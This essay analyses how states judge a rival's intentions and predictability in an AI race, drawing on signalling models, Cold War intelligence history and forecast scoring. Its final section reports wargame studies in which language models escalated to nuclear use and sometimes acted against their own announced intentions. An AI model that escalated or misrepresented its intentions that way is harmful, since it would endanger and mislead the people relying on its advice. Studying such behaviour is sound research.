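Even a fully convincing signal of a state's intentions is evidence only about the government that sent it. The AI race may last ten or fifteen years, and the people in charge by then may want something else. Patell and Guest call this the *type shift problem*, because models of signalling usually assume that each state has a fixed type, while a real state's type can change. They think AI makes the problem worse, because a rival may assume the worst about officials who are about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

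### What changes a state's aims

New leaders are the most visible cause of change in a state's goals. In 2015 Barack Obama's government agreed to lift sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme. Donald Trump's government left the agreement in 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to it. An Iranian analyst who judged Obama's intentions correctly in 2015 could still have been wrong about what the United States would do three years later.

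Domestic politics can have the same effect while the leader stays in office. Jimmy Carter signed the SALT II treaty on nuclear weapons with Leonid Brezhnev in June 1979 and wanted the Senate to approve it. Six months later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Yarhi-Milo records Carter saying that the invasion had destroyed any chance of getting the treaty through.

Leaders also learn that an old aim is not worth its cost. Robert Blackwell, the senior American intelligence officer for the Soviet Union, said in closed testimony that he thought Mikhail Gorbachev had weighed the costs and benefits of involvement in places like Angola and Vietnam and settled on a cheaper approach (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Soviet Task Force*, 1988).

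Growth in a state's own power is the hardest cause to assess. In 1890 the United States had hardly any overseas possessions. By 1899, with the world's largest economy and a new navy, it ruled the Philippines, Puerto Rico and Guam. Americans may have come to want an empire, or some may always have wanted one but lacked the ships, though the difference mattered little to the Filipinos.

An analyst can prepare for some of these changes. Elections and party congresses are scheduled in advance, and a leader who is learning usually leaves evidence in budgets and speeches. The analyst can also measure a rival's growth, but not how that growth affects the rival's aims.

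### Why a stronger state may break a sincere promise

A promise can also fail when the aims behind it never change. The political scientist Robert Powell explained why in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Suppose two states must divide something worth 100 this year and another 100 next year. If they fought now, State B would win 80% of the time, and the winner would take everything in both years. State A is growing, so B's chance of winning will fall to 20% by next year. War costs each side 10.

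If B fights now, it can expect 80% of 200, less 10, which is 150. If it waits, A can give it at most the whole 100 this year. Next year B could expect only 10 from fighting (20% of 100, less 10), so A won't need to offer more than that. Waiting therefore brings B at most 110, so B attacks.

Both states would do better with a deal that gave B 155 over the two years and A 45, since war would give B only 150 and A 30. But B would have to take 100 now and trust A to hand over 55 next year, when A could expect 70 by fighting instead. A might sincerely offer those 55 units and still refuse to hand them over a year later. Powell concludes that if the shift in power is large and fast enough, the state that was once weak is certain to want to go back on its word. If B's chance of winning fell only to 60%, B would have no reason to fight now, because waiting would be worth 150, the same as war.

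This example involves no uncertainty. B knows exactly what A wants, and A wants the same thing in both years. Powell thought theorists of war had concentrated too much on what states do not know about each other, which explains long wars poorly. So even a perfect estimate of a rival's intent would not remove the danger.

A high cost of war can remove the incentive to attack. In *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021), which builds on the same kind of model, a declining power refrains from attacking only if war would cost it enough. If war cost B 60 instead of 10, fighting now would bring it only 100, and A could match that by giving up the whole of this year's prize. Nuclear weapons presumably have this effect between Washington and Beijing. If AI undermined nuclear deterrence, as some fear, it would lower the cost of a preventive war just as the shift in power gave a reason for one.

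### The type-shift model

Patell and Guest add a change of aims to the signalling game in which state A promises restraint and forfeits a stake if it breaks its word. In an appendix, they suppose that a restrained A may turn aggressive before it gains its lead, with probability *p*. B then applies the same threshold as in the earlier game, and refrains from attacking only if

***p* ≤ cost of war ÷ cost of domination**

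With the earlier costs of 20 and 100, B tolerates up to a 20% chance that A will turn aggressive.

One step in this argument does not hold as stated, namely that a change of type can upset the outcome in which both types make the promise and keep it. That outcome exists only if the stake is at least as large as an aggressive state's gain from domination, and a stake that large also binds a restrained A that later turns aggressive. With a gain of 50 and a stake of 60, B can safely wait even if *p* is 100%. The change of aims matters only if it raises the gain above the stake, for instance by bringing in a leader who values domination at 80, or if the stake has meanwhile lost its value. So *p* should be the chance of a change in aims large enough to outweigh the stake, which may be much lower than the chance of an unfriendly successor.

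Patell and Guest also assume B is certain, before any change, that A is restrained. B cannot be certain of that if restrained and aggressive rivals make the same promise. Suppose the stake is too small to bind either type and B already thinks there is a 10% chance that A is aggressive. To keep B's estimate that A is or will become aggressive below 20%, the chance that a restrained A becomes aggressive must be no more than about 11%.

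Their formula does work when the two types act differently. As the earlier game showed, an aggressive state that dreads leaving its lead unused might refuse a stake of 70, so B could be sure that a state accepting it was restrained. Suppose a new leader takes over A after it has accepted. Dominating B would gain him 50 but forfeit the 70, a net loss of 20. He expects to lose 30 if he holds back and B catches up, so he dominates. The gain to compare with the stake must therefore include whatever the leader fears losing through restraint, which makes it 80 here.

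A rival's aims can also soften, which the appendix leaves out. Suppose B thinks there is a 30% chance that A is aggressive, and expects 30% of aggressive governments to become restrained over a decade and 10% of restrained ones to become aggressive. The chance B gives to A being aggressive at the end of the decade is then 28%, slightly lower than today's.

Patell and Guest consider several remedies, including regular diplomacy, which would give B fresh evidence as A's officials change. Rules about respecting other states' sovereignty, written into American AI systems, would help more if a new president could not easily remove them. Patell and Guest's most ambitious idea is a *foreclosure guarantee*, which would make domination impossible whoever governed. One version is an AI that would refuse to help with domination even if its operator ordered it to, but nobody can yet build one that refuses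 so reliably.

### How the risk grows with time

Suppose B is sure that A's present government is restrained, and that no stake would hold back an aggressive successor. A has an 8% chance of getting a new leader each year, and each new leader has a 30% chance of being aggressive. The chance that the present leader is still in power after *n* years is 0.92ⁿ.

| Years from now | Chance that A has had a new leader | Chance that the first successor has arrived and is aggressive | Chance that at least one leader so far has been aggressive |
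|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34% | 10% | 11% |
| 10 | 57% | 17% | 22% |
| 15 | 71% | 21% | 31% |

The risk from the first successor passes B's 20% threshold after a little more than 13 years. On these assumptions, that risk equals the chance that whoever holds office in a given year is aggressive, so it is the right figure if A could dominate B only at one moment. If A would keep its lead for years, B faces a risk from every leader in turn, and the combined risk passes 20% after about nine years.

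The numbers are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. If only 15% of successors were aggressive, the risk from the first successor would never reach 20%. If 30% were aggressive and the yearly chance of a new leader were 15%, the risk would reach 20% in under seven years. A rival that expects to catch up within five years can mostly ignore this risk.

Assuming a constant yearly chance of leadership change suits China better than the United States. China abolished its presidential term limit in 2018, and nobody outside the leadership knows when Xi Jinping, who is 73, will go or who will succeed him. The United States is due to have a new president in January 2029. A Chinese analyst who trusted the current president but gave his successor a 30% chance of being aggressive would see no risk from a change of president until then, when the risk would jump above her threshold. It would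 therefore matter a good deal to her whether a decisive American lead was likely to come before or after that date.

### Operational code analysis

Analysts might estimate the chance that a leader is or will become aggressive from what the leader says. *Operational code analysis* is a method of working out a leader's basic beliefs about politics from speeches and writings. Nathan Leites developed the idea in a study of the Soviet Politburo in the early 1950s. In 1969 Alexander George reduced it to ten questions. Five concern how the leader sees the political world, such as whether it is hostile and how much anyone can control events, and five concern how the leader thinks he should act in it.

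Since the 1990s researchers have mostly answered these questions by counting verbs, usually with software. For each verb, the program records who is acting and whether the action is cooperative, such as promising or rewarding, or hostile, such as threatening or punishing. If a leader describes other people's actions with 70 cooperative verbs and 30 hostile ones, his view of the world scores 0.70 − 0.30 = +0.40. The verbs he uses for his own and his country's actions indicate what strategy he prefers. Comparing scores from different years should show whether his beliefs are changing.

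Researchers have applied the method to China's defence white papers from 1998 to 2015, treating them as the shared beliefs of three generations of leaders. They found important changes in a few of the scores, and a less friendly view of the political world in the papers from Xi's time. Other researchers compared Xi's conduct in two 2014 crises, over a Chinese oil rig in waters that Vietnam claims and over a Chinese fighter's interception of an American P-8 patrol aircraft, with Hu Jintao's conduct in 2011 and 2012. They used the scores to judge whether each leader thought he was winning or losing, because prospect theory holds that people take more risks to avoid a loss. They described Xi's behaviour as "confident accommodation".

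A leader could well see the world as hostile and still feel able to manage it, so the two results are compatible, but they are not much help in forecasting. Committees of officials draft white papers, and new drafters could change the scores while the leaders' beliefs stayed the same. The topic of a speech can also change its score. If ten verbs in a hundred were hostile instead of cooperative, the score in the example would fall from +0.40 to +0.20, and a speech about Taiwan might differ that much from one about the climate. An analyst can reduce that problem by comparing speeches on the same subject to the same kind of audience, but she cannot do much about leaders who choose their words because foreigners are listening.

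The method is weakest when applied to successors, which is where it matters most for the type-shift model. Officials waiting for promotion in a one-party state repeat the Party's phrases. Anyone who scored Gorbachev's published speeches from before 1985 would have found mostly standard Soviet language.

Reading speeches closely, without counting words, is an older approach. The Asan Forum's *The Persistent, Soaring Ambitions of Xi Jinping's "New Era"* notes that a community of scholars with its own English-language journals studied Soviet ideology during the Cold War, and that nothing comparable exists for Beijing's ideology. But that community did not prepare Washington very well for Gorbachev.

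### Gorbachev

When Gorbachev came to power in March 1985, Ronald Reagan believed the Soviet Union wanted to dominate the world. Yarhi-Milo traces Reagan's change of mind almost month by month. In December 1985 he still thought Gorbachev was dedicated to traditional Soviet goals, and in 1986 he said he had "no illusions". He began to reconsider in 1987, when Gorbachev accepted the American proposal on intermediate-range missiles. Reagan later wrote that in the spring of that year something was evidently happening, but "we still didn't know what it was".

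That September his national security adviser, Frank Carlucci, told Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* why reform at home was not enough. Nikita Khrushchev had released more prisoners than Gorbachev had, he said, and the Soviets had some 30,000 more troops in Afghanistan than in Carter's time. This was a fair argument, and withdrawal from Afghanistan could serve as a test. The same month, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, privately told the secretary of state, George Shultz, that the troops would leave. They began to go in the spring of 1988.

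Reagan and Shultz took the withdrawal to mean the end of the Brezhnev Doctrine, Moscow's claim since 1968 that it could intervene to keep communist governments in power. They were also impressed by Gorbachev's proposals for contested elections with secret ballots, term limits and independent courts. Asked in Moscow that year about his phrase "evil empire", Reagan said it belonged to "another time, another era". His reasons were also personal, as he had come to like Gorbachev over four summits, and some of the people on lists he had handed over were being allowed to leave the Soviet Union.

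Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary until late 1987, watched the same events and never changed his mind. He wrote in 1990 that neither the missile treaty nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant the Soviet Union had given up its aggressive designs. In 2002 he was still pointing out that Gorbachev was a committed communist.

In joint estimates from 1985 to 1987, US intelligence agencies judged that Gorbachev wanted calmer relations so that the West would arm less while he rebuilt Soviet strength. They assumed that a failing economy had changed Soviet tactics but not Soviet aims. In a 1986 speech, Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director, accused Moscow of plotting to control the oilfields of the Middle East, the Panama Canal and the minerals of southern Africa. According to The Nation's *The Evil Abstraction*, he later admitted to the Senate that he had no data to support these "personal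 views".

Some of his own analysts were doing better. Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's office of Soviet analysis, defended its record in *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union*. The office tried to dissent from a 1986 estimate of future Soviet nuclear forces because paying for the projected forces would have ruined Gorbachev's economic plans. In June 1988 it reported a good chance of a significant unilateral cut in Soviet defence spending. MacEachin had a reputation to protect, but others can check the papers he cited. His analysts had considered what Gorbachev would have to give up to achieve his goals, instead of counting the missiles he already had.

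Their view did not prevail. In November 1988 the agencies jointly judged that Moscow preferred to negotiate mutual cuts with NATO. They acknowledged that it might make a gesture, such as withdrawing some troops from Hungary. Two weeks later, on 7 December, Gorbachev announced at the United Nations that he would cut 500,000 men, about a tenth of his forces, without asking for anything in return.

Soviet records published by the National Security Archive (2008), a research institute in Washington, help explain the surprise. In the summer of 1988 Gorbachev's advisers still thought of the reductions as part of a mutual deal. Gorbachev did not decide to act alone until late October. On 3 November he told the full Politburo that the cuts would be unilateral, but gave no figures. So the American estimate was only a few weeks out of date, and even a spy in the Politburo could not have reported the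 number.

MacEachin was testifying to the Senate intelligence committee as Gorbachev began to speak. The National Security Archive says that he disparaged the rumours of very large cuts, but the transcript published by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence shows that he was less dismissive. He said the story might be "plausible but totally unfounded", then added that he had seen enough of Gorbachev to rule nothing out. After the news arrived, he admitted that if his office had predicted a cut of 500,000 a week earlier, "we would have been told we were crazy". It had struggled to get a hearing for predictions of 50,000 or 60,000. He said the CIA had never really studied the Soviet Union as a political system that might transform itself, and could not have published such a study if it had. In terms of Bayes' rule, the agencies had given that hypothesis prior odds of almost zero, so evidence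 with any ordinary likelihood ratio would have left it improbable.

After the speech, President-elect George H. W. Bush told Gorbachev that he "would need a little time to review the issues", and the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *CIA National Intelligence Estimate* describes an administration split over how to respond. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Must Do More to Reach Arms Cut Goal, U.S. Says* reported that in the spring of 1989 the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency complained that Moscow had not said whether a promised 14.2% cut in its defence budget applied to 1988 spending or to later plans, or whether it allowed for inflation. Another American assessment in the Rosenzweig Center's collection noted that the Soviets were not formally obliged to make the cuts and could adjust them as they went. By October an intelligence memorandum, *Status of Soviet Unilateral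 Withdrawals*, confirmed that troops were leaving but warned that the remaining force would be more modern and effective.

These were sensible questions, and the agencies also asked the one most relevant here, whether Soviet goals would last. In their April 1989 estimate, they broadly agreed about Soviet policy for the next five to seven years but disagreed about what would follow. Some analysts thought Gorbachev wanted time for the Soviet Union to recover, and others thought he had changed his mind about what it needed. The agencies revised their view in mid-1989, but five days after the Berlin Wall fell that November, they published an estimate that still warned of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

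The National Security Archive argues that Bush's caution wasted at least a year in which deep cuts in nuclear weapons were available. Its evidence comes mostly from Gorbachev's own circle, which had reason to think so, and Bush could not read the Politburo's minutes at the time. But doubts about whether Gorbachev's aims would last were a reason to hurry. Bush and Gorbachev signed START, the treaty that cut long-range nuclear weapons, on 31 July 1991. On 19 August hardliners attempted a coup against Gorbachev, which failed within days, and by the end of the year the Soviet Union had dissolved. If a coup had succeeded before the signing, there might have been no treaty.

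### AI targets, chip rules and company pledges

China's declared aims for AI look steady by comparison. Beijing set a 2030 target in 2017 and kept it after the American chip controls of October 2022 and the release of ChatGPT a month later. But nine years is only weak evidence that the target is stable. If Beijing had an 8% chance of dropping it each year, it would still have kept it for nine years 47% of the time. With a 2% yearly chance, it would have done so 83% of the time, which is only about 1.8 times as likely. The whole period also falls under one leader, so it provides no evidence of what a successor would do. The 2026 Five-Year Plan also calls for exploring paths to AGI, which shows that a government can keep an old target while adding a larger one.

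American rules on chips have been much less stable. In January 2025 Joe Biden's government issued a rule limiting how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy, and Trump's government scrapped it in May, before companies had to comply. Trump's officials blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, said in July that they would allow them, and in December agreed to sales of the much more powerful H200. The changes in policy towards China all happened under one president, so a Chinese analyst who watched only for a new leader would have missed them.

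Officials defended both blocking and allowing chip sales as ways to keep the United States ahead, and they kept using the language of dominance throughout, so she should not conclude that American aims changed each time. She has learned that Washington keeps its aim but readily changes its rules. That gives Beijing a good reason to go on making its own chips even when American ones are on sale. The two governments' turn towards talks on AI in September 2026 is too recent to show whether either has changed its aims.

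Company pledges can be even shorter-lived. In 2023 Anthropic promised in its safety policy to pause development of its models if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in a new version of the policy in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that under the new policy the firm would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had the same leader and still said it cared about safety. But the promise had become harder to keep as rivals drew close, and the firm lost only some of its reputation by breaking it.

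A Chinese analyst could fairly count this against Anthropic's call for a worldwide slowdown seven months later. The new policy does give observers something they can check, because the firm has stated in advance when its restraint will lapse. But it offers little reassurance about a race, because if every laboratory adopted the same condition, none would have to pause while the race was close.

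## Judging how predictably a rival will act

Even a government whose aims never change can surprise other states, so an analyst judging a rival's predictability must forecast particular acts, such as whether Beijing will answer a new chip ban by cutting off rare earth exports, or whether Washington will try to sabotage a Chinese data centre. Unlike most judgements about intent, such forecasts soon turn out right or wrong, so she can record how often she is right.

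### Scoring forecasts

A forecast needs a probability, a deadline and an event that everyone can recognise. The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. Each event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, and the score is the average squared difference between that number and the forecast probability. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. Someone who forecasts 50% every time scores 0.25.

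Suppose three analysts forecast each month whether a rival's navy will hold exercises near a disputed island. Over ten months, the navy holds them three times.

| Analyst | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30% every month | 0.21 |
| Second | 75% in four months, including the three with exercises, and 0% in the other six | 0.075 |
| Third | 100% in the same four months and 0% in the other six | 0.10 |

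The first analyst has perfect *calibration*, because the events she rates at 30% happen 30% of the time. But she has no *discrimination*, because she cannot tell the months with exercises from the months without. The second analyst has both. The third can tell the months apart as well as the second, but her one false alarm counts against her more because she was certain.

Anyone who knows how often the navy holds exercises can match the first analyst's score of 0.21, so that score is the baseline. The second analyst's forecasts have 64% less error than the baseline, which makes the navy fairly predictable for her. Someone without her sources might not be able to predict it at all, and even she might be unable to forecast what the same government will do on trade.

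### Likelihood and confidence

Governments mostly express forecasts in words rather than numbers, and readers can misjudge the odds the writer meant. In 1961 American military planners thought a landing by Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had about a 30% chance of success. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". General David Gray, who wrote the report, later claimed he had expected people to read this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as encouragement.

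Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires American intelligence analysts to choose from a fixed list of terms when they state how likely something is. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, issued the directive.

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
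| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

These bands can be too wide to guide a decision. In the earlier examples, the threatened state did better by attacking once the chance that its rival was aggressive passed 20%. If its analysts called aggression "unlikely", that would sound reassuring, even though attacking would be the better choice at nearly every probability the word covers.

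ICD 203 separates likelihood from *confidence*, which depends on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic of the argument and the analyst's understanding of the subject. Suppose 30 of 100 similar naval incidents have ended in shooting. An analyst can estimate with some confidence that the next one has a 30% chance of ending the same way, because one more shooting would raise her estimate only to 31%. If she had seen only ten incidents, three of which ended in shooting, she might also say 30%, but with less confidence, because one more would raise it to 36%.

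ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that Beijing will probably retaliate" leaves a reader unsure whether retaliation is nearly certain or only probable. But researchers at the National Intelligence University point out that the directive did not define the confidence levels, and that analysts and agencies use them inconsistently.

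### How well forecasters do

David Mandel, a Canadian defence scientist, and Alan Barnes, a former intelligence official, scored 1,514 forecasts from Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat. The forecasts came from two teams covering the Middle East and Africa (Yirka, 2014, *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*). One forecast, published in the magazine Policy Options, rated it "very unlikely" that either of two countries would decide on an offensive war within six months.

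The Canadian analysts had good calibration and discrimination. Their main fault was underconfidence, and more extreme probabilities would have improved their scores. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones.

This was surprising because Philip Tetlock had found in 2005 that political experts forecast poorly. In *Judging political judgment*, a commentary on the Canadian study, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) warned that the two results were hard to compare. Tetlock's experts had done worst on forecasts that often reached five years or more ahead. In the Canadian study, 59% of forecasts covered less than six months and 96% less than a year. The Canadian forecasters also had to answer for their judgements, while Tetlock's experts were anonymous. Over half the Canadian forecasts had near-perfect scores of 0 or 0.01, which suggests that many of the questions were easy.

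A later study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts and found no support for the idea that easy topics explained the good results. Analysts did as well on the key judgements in their reports as on their other forecasts. But the study could convert only 2,013 of the forecasts into numbers, and the wording of the other 44% made them impossible to score. The Canadian results therefore partly answer Tetlock and Mellers but do not address their point about time. They do not show that anyone can forecast a government's conduct five years ahead.

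Tetlock and Barbara Mellers also led a team, the Good Judgment Project, in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* covers two years of it, in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. People who forecast well in one period tended to do so in the next, so their success was more than luck. The better forecasters scored higher on tests of reasoning and political knowledge and were more open-minded. Training in probability and working in teams also improved forecasts.

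The project called its best forecasters *superforecasters*. Tetlock and Mellers report that the project's best teams scored about as well as the Canadian analysts over similar periods. They also cite a newspaper account that the tournament's methods outperformed American intelligence analysts, but outsiders could not check this because the analysts' scores were secret. Most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy, according to Mandel and Irwin (2021) in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*.

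### AI forecasters in 2026

AI systems now compete with the superforecasters. Most claims about how well these systems forecast rely on ForecastBench, a benchmark that asks about events whose outcome nobody yet knows. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the benchmark takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases of armed conflicts, economic figures and share prices.

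In late 2025, superforecasters still led AI by 0.017 Brier points on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) had already claimed parity for its own system. In July 2026 the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. That month, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that a few top superforecasters were no longer confident of beating AI.

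Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. In *Not So Fast*, it objected that the human scores all date from 2024. Around April 2026, in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), it put the superforecasters' score on market questions at 0.039 and the best AI's at 0.059.

ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price along with each market question. A pseudonymous forum analysis, Dominus (2026), found that none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by August 2026, including the superforecasters' median, had beaten that price after correcting for the number of tests. A high score on these questions may therefore show little more than skill at copying the market.

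The best AI forecasting systems are probably close to the best human forecasters on short-range public questions. They appeal to an analyst studying a rival mainly because they are cheap enough to run on thousands of questions a day. But there is often no useful prediction market on what a few people in Beijing or Washington will secretly decide, and a database of past conflicts is little help in predicting a first-ever attack on an AI laboratory.

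### Do good averages carry over to rare acts?

If one of 100 confrontations between two states leads to war, a forecaster who puts the chance of war at 0% every time gets a Brier score of 0.01. So does a forecaster who says 20% in the ten most dangerous confrontations, including the one that leads to war, and 0% in the rest.

The two forecasters would not be equally useful to their governments. Suppose a government loses 1 unit each time it goes on alert, and 50 if it is surprised while not on alert. The second forecaster's government goes on alert ten times and loses 10 units, while the first's never goes on alert and loses 50. The Brier score doesn't capture this difference because it penalizes overprediction and underprediction equally. Tetlock and Mellers similarly point out that analysts should not expect public acclaim if their only error was missing World War III.

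A peaceful outcome can also make a forecaster look better than she was. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of a deadly clash between China and Japan in the East China Sea. If none happens by the deadline, the question looks easy afterwards, even if one nervous junior officer nearly started a war. Forecasters of rare events may need decades to find out whether their 5% estimates should have been 1% or 15%.

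Rivals also try much harder to hide an attack than a trade delegation, and a leader may not decide whether to attack until the last moment. Three such decisions suggest where forecasts go wrong.

### Missiles in Cuba, 1962

On 19 September 1962 the American intelligence agencies judged in a special estimate that Moscow was sending large quantities of weapons to Cuba mainly to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. They wrote that basing nuclear missiles on the island would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". The first missiles had arrived earlier that month, and an American spy plane photographed their launch sites on 14 October.

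Sherman Kent, who headed the CIA office that drafted the estimate, writes in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964) that his staff had no direct evidence of missiles. The CIA's inspector general later found eight reports, out of more than a thousand, that could have pointed to them. Kent thought that two or three of these deserved real attention, and none had arrived by 19 September.

His analysts therefore reasoned from precedent. Soviet leaders had been careful in earlier crises, and the analysts assumed that Moscow knew how furious Americans were about Castro and would not take such a risk. Kent later wrote that "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". He thought statesmen are usually predictable because they are sane and well informed, consult advisers and know their country's traditions. When one of them departs from this pattern and there is no hard evidence of his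 plans, analysts will probably miss it.

Kent took some comfort from having judged the American reaction correctly when Khrushchev had not, but his task was to forecast Khrushchev. Smith (2007) argues in *The Perils of Analysis* that the analysts never tested their assumption that Moscow understood American anger. The estimate was right about Khrushchev's main motive, since he did fear that the United States would invade Cuba. Analysts expected that fear to lead him to send defensive weapons, but he sent nuclear missiles because he thought Washington would not dare to attack once they were ready to fire. The Soviet precedent of not basing such missiles abroad was also weaker than it looked, since the Soviet Union had briefly based medium-range missiles in East Germany in 1959.

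John McCone, the director of central intelligence, had warned since August of offensive missiles in Cuba. He reasoned that the Soviets were unlikely to install so many anti-aircraft missiles there unless they had something important to protect.

Kent feared that worst-case estimates would make policymakers either stop listening or panic. That was a good reason not to predict nuclear missiles in Cuba on the evidence he had, but he could still have put the chance at 10%. Washington had cut back spy flights over the island in September for fear of losing a plane to the new anti-aircraft missiles, and a 10% chance of nuclear missiles would have been a good reason to restore the flights sooner.

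### Israel's "Concept", 1973

Israeli intelligence had much better evidence about Egypt, which may have made matters worse. Its analysts believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike Israel's airfields and missiles that could deter Israel from bombing Egyptian cities, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis later called this theory "the Concept".

Israel had learned this partly from Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of the late president Gamal Abdel Nasser, and for some time it accurately described Egyptian thinking. But in October 1972 President Anwar Sadat told his generals that they would fight with the weapons they had. He planned to cross the Suez Canal, hold a strip of Sinai under cover of Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles, and force the great powers to negotiate.

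Israel was right that Egypt could not reconquer Sinai, but Sadat did not need to reconquer it to achieve his aims. Under the Concept, Israeli analysts assumed that a state goes to war only if it can win on the battlefield. They also treated a condition Sadat had set for himself as permanent.

False alarms also made prediction harder. In May 1973 Israel partly mobilised, at considerable cost, when Egypt seemed to be preparing for war. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, had thought war unlikely, and he was right. By 5 October the Egyptian army was massed on the canal and Soviet families were hurriedly leaving Egypt and Syria. Zeira's analysts described the preparations but still judged war unlikely. Egypt and Syria attacked the next afternoon, and more than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

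Egypt held exercises on the canal regularly, so the massed troops were weak evidence. The departing families were much stronger evidence, because an exercise gives no reason to evacuate children. If the analysts had started with a 2% chance of war and thought the evacuation 20 times as likely before a war as at other times, Bayes' rule would have raised their estimate to 29%. That was ample reason to start calling up the reserves, since the call-up took a day or two.

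### Russia's invasion of Ukraine, 2022

In November 2021 William Burns, the director of the CIA, flew to Moscow to warn that the United States knew Vladimir Putin was preparing to invade Ukraine. The United States then shared its intelligence with allies and published an unusual amount of it. On 18 February 2022, six days before the invasion began, President Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to invade.

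Several allies had seen the same troops but doubted that Russia would invade. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, said afterwards that French intelligence had expected a conquest of Ukraine to be monstrously costly and thought Russia had other options. Kent had reasoned the same way about Cuba. The French were right about the cost, but Putin evidently expected a quick victory. Forecasting his decision required knowing what he believed about Ukraine, even though he was mistaken.

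American analysts correctly predicted that Putin would invade Ukraine because they had evidence of the plan itself and did not have to decide whether it was sensible. They did worse at predicting the outcome. Many American officials shared Putin's low opinion of Ukraine's defences and expected Kyiv to fall within days.

The American warning failed to stop the invasion. If it had succeeded, the agencies' forecast would have been scored as wrong, because a Brier score counts a deterred attack as a false alarm. Nobody can tell how many past forecasts scored as false alarms were warnings that prevented an attack.

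These cases are well known because they ended in surprise or war, so they are poor evidence of how often analysts fail. Kent was fair to point out that hundreds of routine estimates had been correct.

### Unpredictability on purpose

Some leaders try to be hard to predict. The economist Thomas Schelling described the "rationality of irrationality", the bargaining advantage of seeming willing to do something ruinous. Richard Nixon called his version the "madman theory". He wanted North Vietnam to believe he might use nuclear weapons if he lost his temper.

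Seeming reckless can help a state win concessions. Suppose state A demands something worth 10 to state B, and each would lose 100 in a war. If B is sure that A's government is sane, B ignores the threat, because a sane government would not fight over so little. But if B thinks there is a 15% chance that A's leader is reckless enough to attack, refusing has an expected value of −6.5 (85% of 10, less 15% of 100), and B does better to give way, which is worth 0.

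But a reckless leader might attack even if B gives way. If B thinks the chance of that is more than 6.5%, it should refuse. The madman's threats work only if his promises are reliable, and few people are known for both recklessness and keeping their promises. This weakness is serious in an AI race, because a state near a decisive lead needs its rival to believe in its restraint. A reputation for recklessness could make the rival think the danger is high enough to attack first.

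In October 1969 Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert and sent armed bombers on patrol over the far north, hoping that Moscow would press North Vietnam to settle. Moscow gave no sign of doing so, and American troops stayed in Vietnam for more than three more years. In a 2021 study, the political scientist Roseanne McManus used news reports to identify leaders with reputations for madness. She reported that such a reputation hurt a state's general ability to deter challenges. In a crisis, it was sometimes harmful and helped only under certain conditions.

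### Do AI advisers make states harder to predict?

Officials in many countries are considering language models as advisers in a crisis. Researchers first tested the idea with wargames in 2024, using models that are now several generations old. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that all five models they tested escalated in simulated conflicts, in ways that were hard to predict. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, summarises their finding that the models were more aggressive than the experts, easily influenced by the wording of the scenario, and poor at adjusting to different opponents.

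Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, then ran 21 longer games, with 329 turns in all. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. They led two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. They chose from 30 actions described in plain words, which Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender, through 0 for a return to the starting positions and 450 for a first nuclear strike on a military target, to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

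| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Actions that matched the announcement | Average forecasting error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 72% | 85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 75% | 97 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 50% | 149 |

The wins exclude games in which a model played itself. At least one side used nuclear weapons on the battlefield in 95% of games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and a rule that randomly made nuclear actions more extreme pushed GPT-5.2 into it twice. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something. Opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

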